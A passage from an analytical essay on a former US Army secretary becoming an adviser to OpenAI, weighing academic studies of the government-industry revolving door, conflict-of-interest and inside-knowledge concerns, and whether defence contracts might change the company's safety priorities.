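The result applies only partly to Driscoll. He advises one company and is not known to lobby for it, and the law limits his contacts much more than those of a typical former Senate aide. The study still suggests that his value to OpenAI depends partly on Vance's career. That value would probably fall if Vance left politics in 2029 and rise if Vance became president.

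Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014) that lobbyists often changed subjects when the politicians they knew moved to different committees. Lobbyists selling expertise would tend to stay with the subjects they know. Expertise earned lobbyists some extra money, but connections earned considerably more. This is a reason to doubt that companies hire former officials purely for what they know, although an adviser who trains engineers has to know something about the subject.

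*The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), by Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser, comes closer to Driscoll's case. It covered Senate-confirmed appointees at the Defense Department under six administrations, and compared companies' share prices around appointment announcements with the prices expected from wider market movements. Prices rose unusually when a company's people joined the Pentagon or when a company hired former officials. Investors evidently expected these people to be worth more than they cost. But the study measured investors' expectations, which may rest on expertise as well as favours, and a company can give a former official a more powerful job than Driscoll's.

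### Might officials favour a future employer?

Lee also told Fortune that Driscoll's new role could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. Most of the other critics cited below objected to earlier hires or to the February agreement, so their arguments apply to Driscoll only indirectly.

An official who hopes for a job with a company may treat it gently while still in office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found signs of this among US patent examiners, who approved more patents for firms that later hired them.

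But job prospects can also make officials tougher, because aggressive enforcement shows future employers how good they are. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues examined 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Enforcement tended to be tougher when the lawyers later joined firms that defended companies against the regulator.

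Driscoll's work did not closely resemble either job, since he mostly set policy for the whole Army. The decision that deserves the most scrutiny is the software directive he signed shortly before leaving. It seems unlikely to have been a favour to OpenAI, because it may also help thousands of other firms and Driscoll had been pushing the Army towards commercial technology for more than a year.

The Army commissioned Kevin Weil while he was OpenAI's product chief, which connected the two organizations but is not evidence that Driscoll was promised a job. Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025) described the commissioning as part of a wider move towards defence work in Silicon Valley.

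OpenAI and Driscoll could largely answer the objection by saying when they first discussed a job. If the talks began after September 2, he could not have been negotiating with the company while he wrote rules that might help it.

### Is OpenAI buying inside knowledge?

The Revolving Door Project wrote that former officials bring "a fountain of knowledge" and could give OpenAI an advantage in defence contracting. Driscoll knows which programmes the Army considers weak, what it can afford and how its senior officers argue with one another. He can legally share much of this with his new colleagues.

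The argument for letting Driscoll share what he knows is that poorly informed suppliers waste public money. A contractor with better advice might have warned the Army sooner that its requirements for the Booker were incompatible. Barring former officials from the companies that know most about AI would also make it harder for the government to recruit from those companies. Driscoll came to the Army from finance, and he might have refused the job if it would have ended his business career.

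When discussing Biden's officials, the Revolving Door Project answered this kind of argument by saying that "the private sector is not just AI", meaning that they could work elsewhere. Driscoll could too, since he had a career in investment to return to. But the same reasoning would send former officials to industries where their knowledge is less useful, and both the company and the public might lose something.

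The stronger objection is that the hire is unfair to other suppliers. A small drone company can't hire a former Army secretary, so it competes for the same contracts with less understanding of the Army. Forbidding the hire would remove OpenAI's advantage, but the Army could also reduce it by explaining its plans to all suppliers equally. Driscoll's reforms moved toward this by having the Army publish problems and invite any company to offer a solution.

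Hires like this also raise a broader concern about who governs. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) worries in *What OpenAI Having Chuck Schumer’s Daughter as a Lobbyist Tells Us* that powerful people in both parties are deeply intertwined with the companies that the public is organizing against. Voters who want stricter AI rules could elect either party and still find its former officials working for OpenAI. The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep people who have worked for AI companies out of senior posts. That would reduce their influence but also deprive the government of some of the few people who have seen how these companies work.

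### Will military business change OpenAI's priorities?

Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation in March shows that people who accept military work can share this worry. She called her objection "a governance concern first and foremost" and said such matters were too important for the company to rush, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*. A company that wants more government contracts may rush again, or interpret its own limits loosely when a large customer complains.

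The worry predates the February agreement. Fortune (2024) reported that when Nakasone, a general who had run the NSA, joined the board in 2024, OpenAI said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors". Responsible Statecraft objected that the company should not use safety concerns to "ram through" such an appointment. OpenAI had just created its safety committee after several people who thought it was neglecting safety had left. Nakasone knows a great deal about keeping hackers out, but that is different from making sure a model does what people want.

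OpenAI has since brought in people with that second kind of expertise. Christiano, who joined the board in September, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI aligned with human interests, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He came from a government post. Moving between government and industry can therefore strengthen a lab's safety work as well as its sales, depending on whom the lab hires and how much power it gives them.

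OpenAI had military business before Driscoll joined and would have kept it without him. He might make that work safer. As a former cavalry officer, he can tell engineers that an exhausted captain will approve whatever the software recommends, which OpenAI needs to know if human judgment is to be a real safeguard. But as secretary he mainly pressed the Army to buy new technology faster, and he is not known for wanting to slow its adoption. His effect on OpenAI's caution will depend on whether its staff ask him about how soldiers might misuse a model as well as about selling to the Army.
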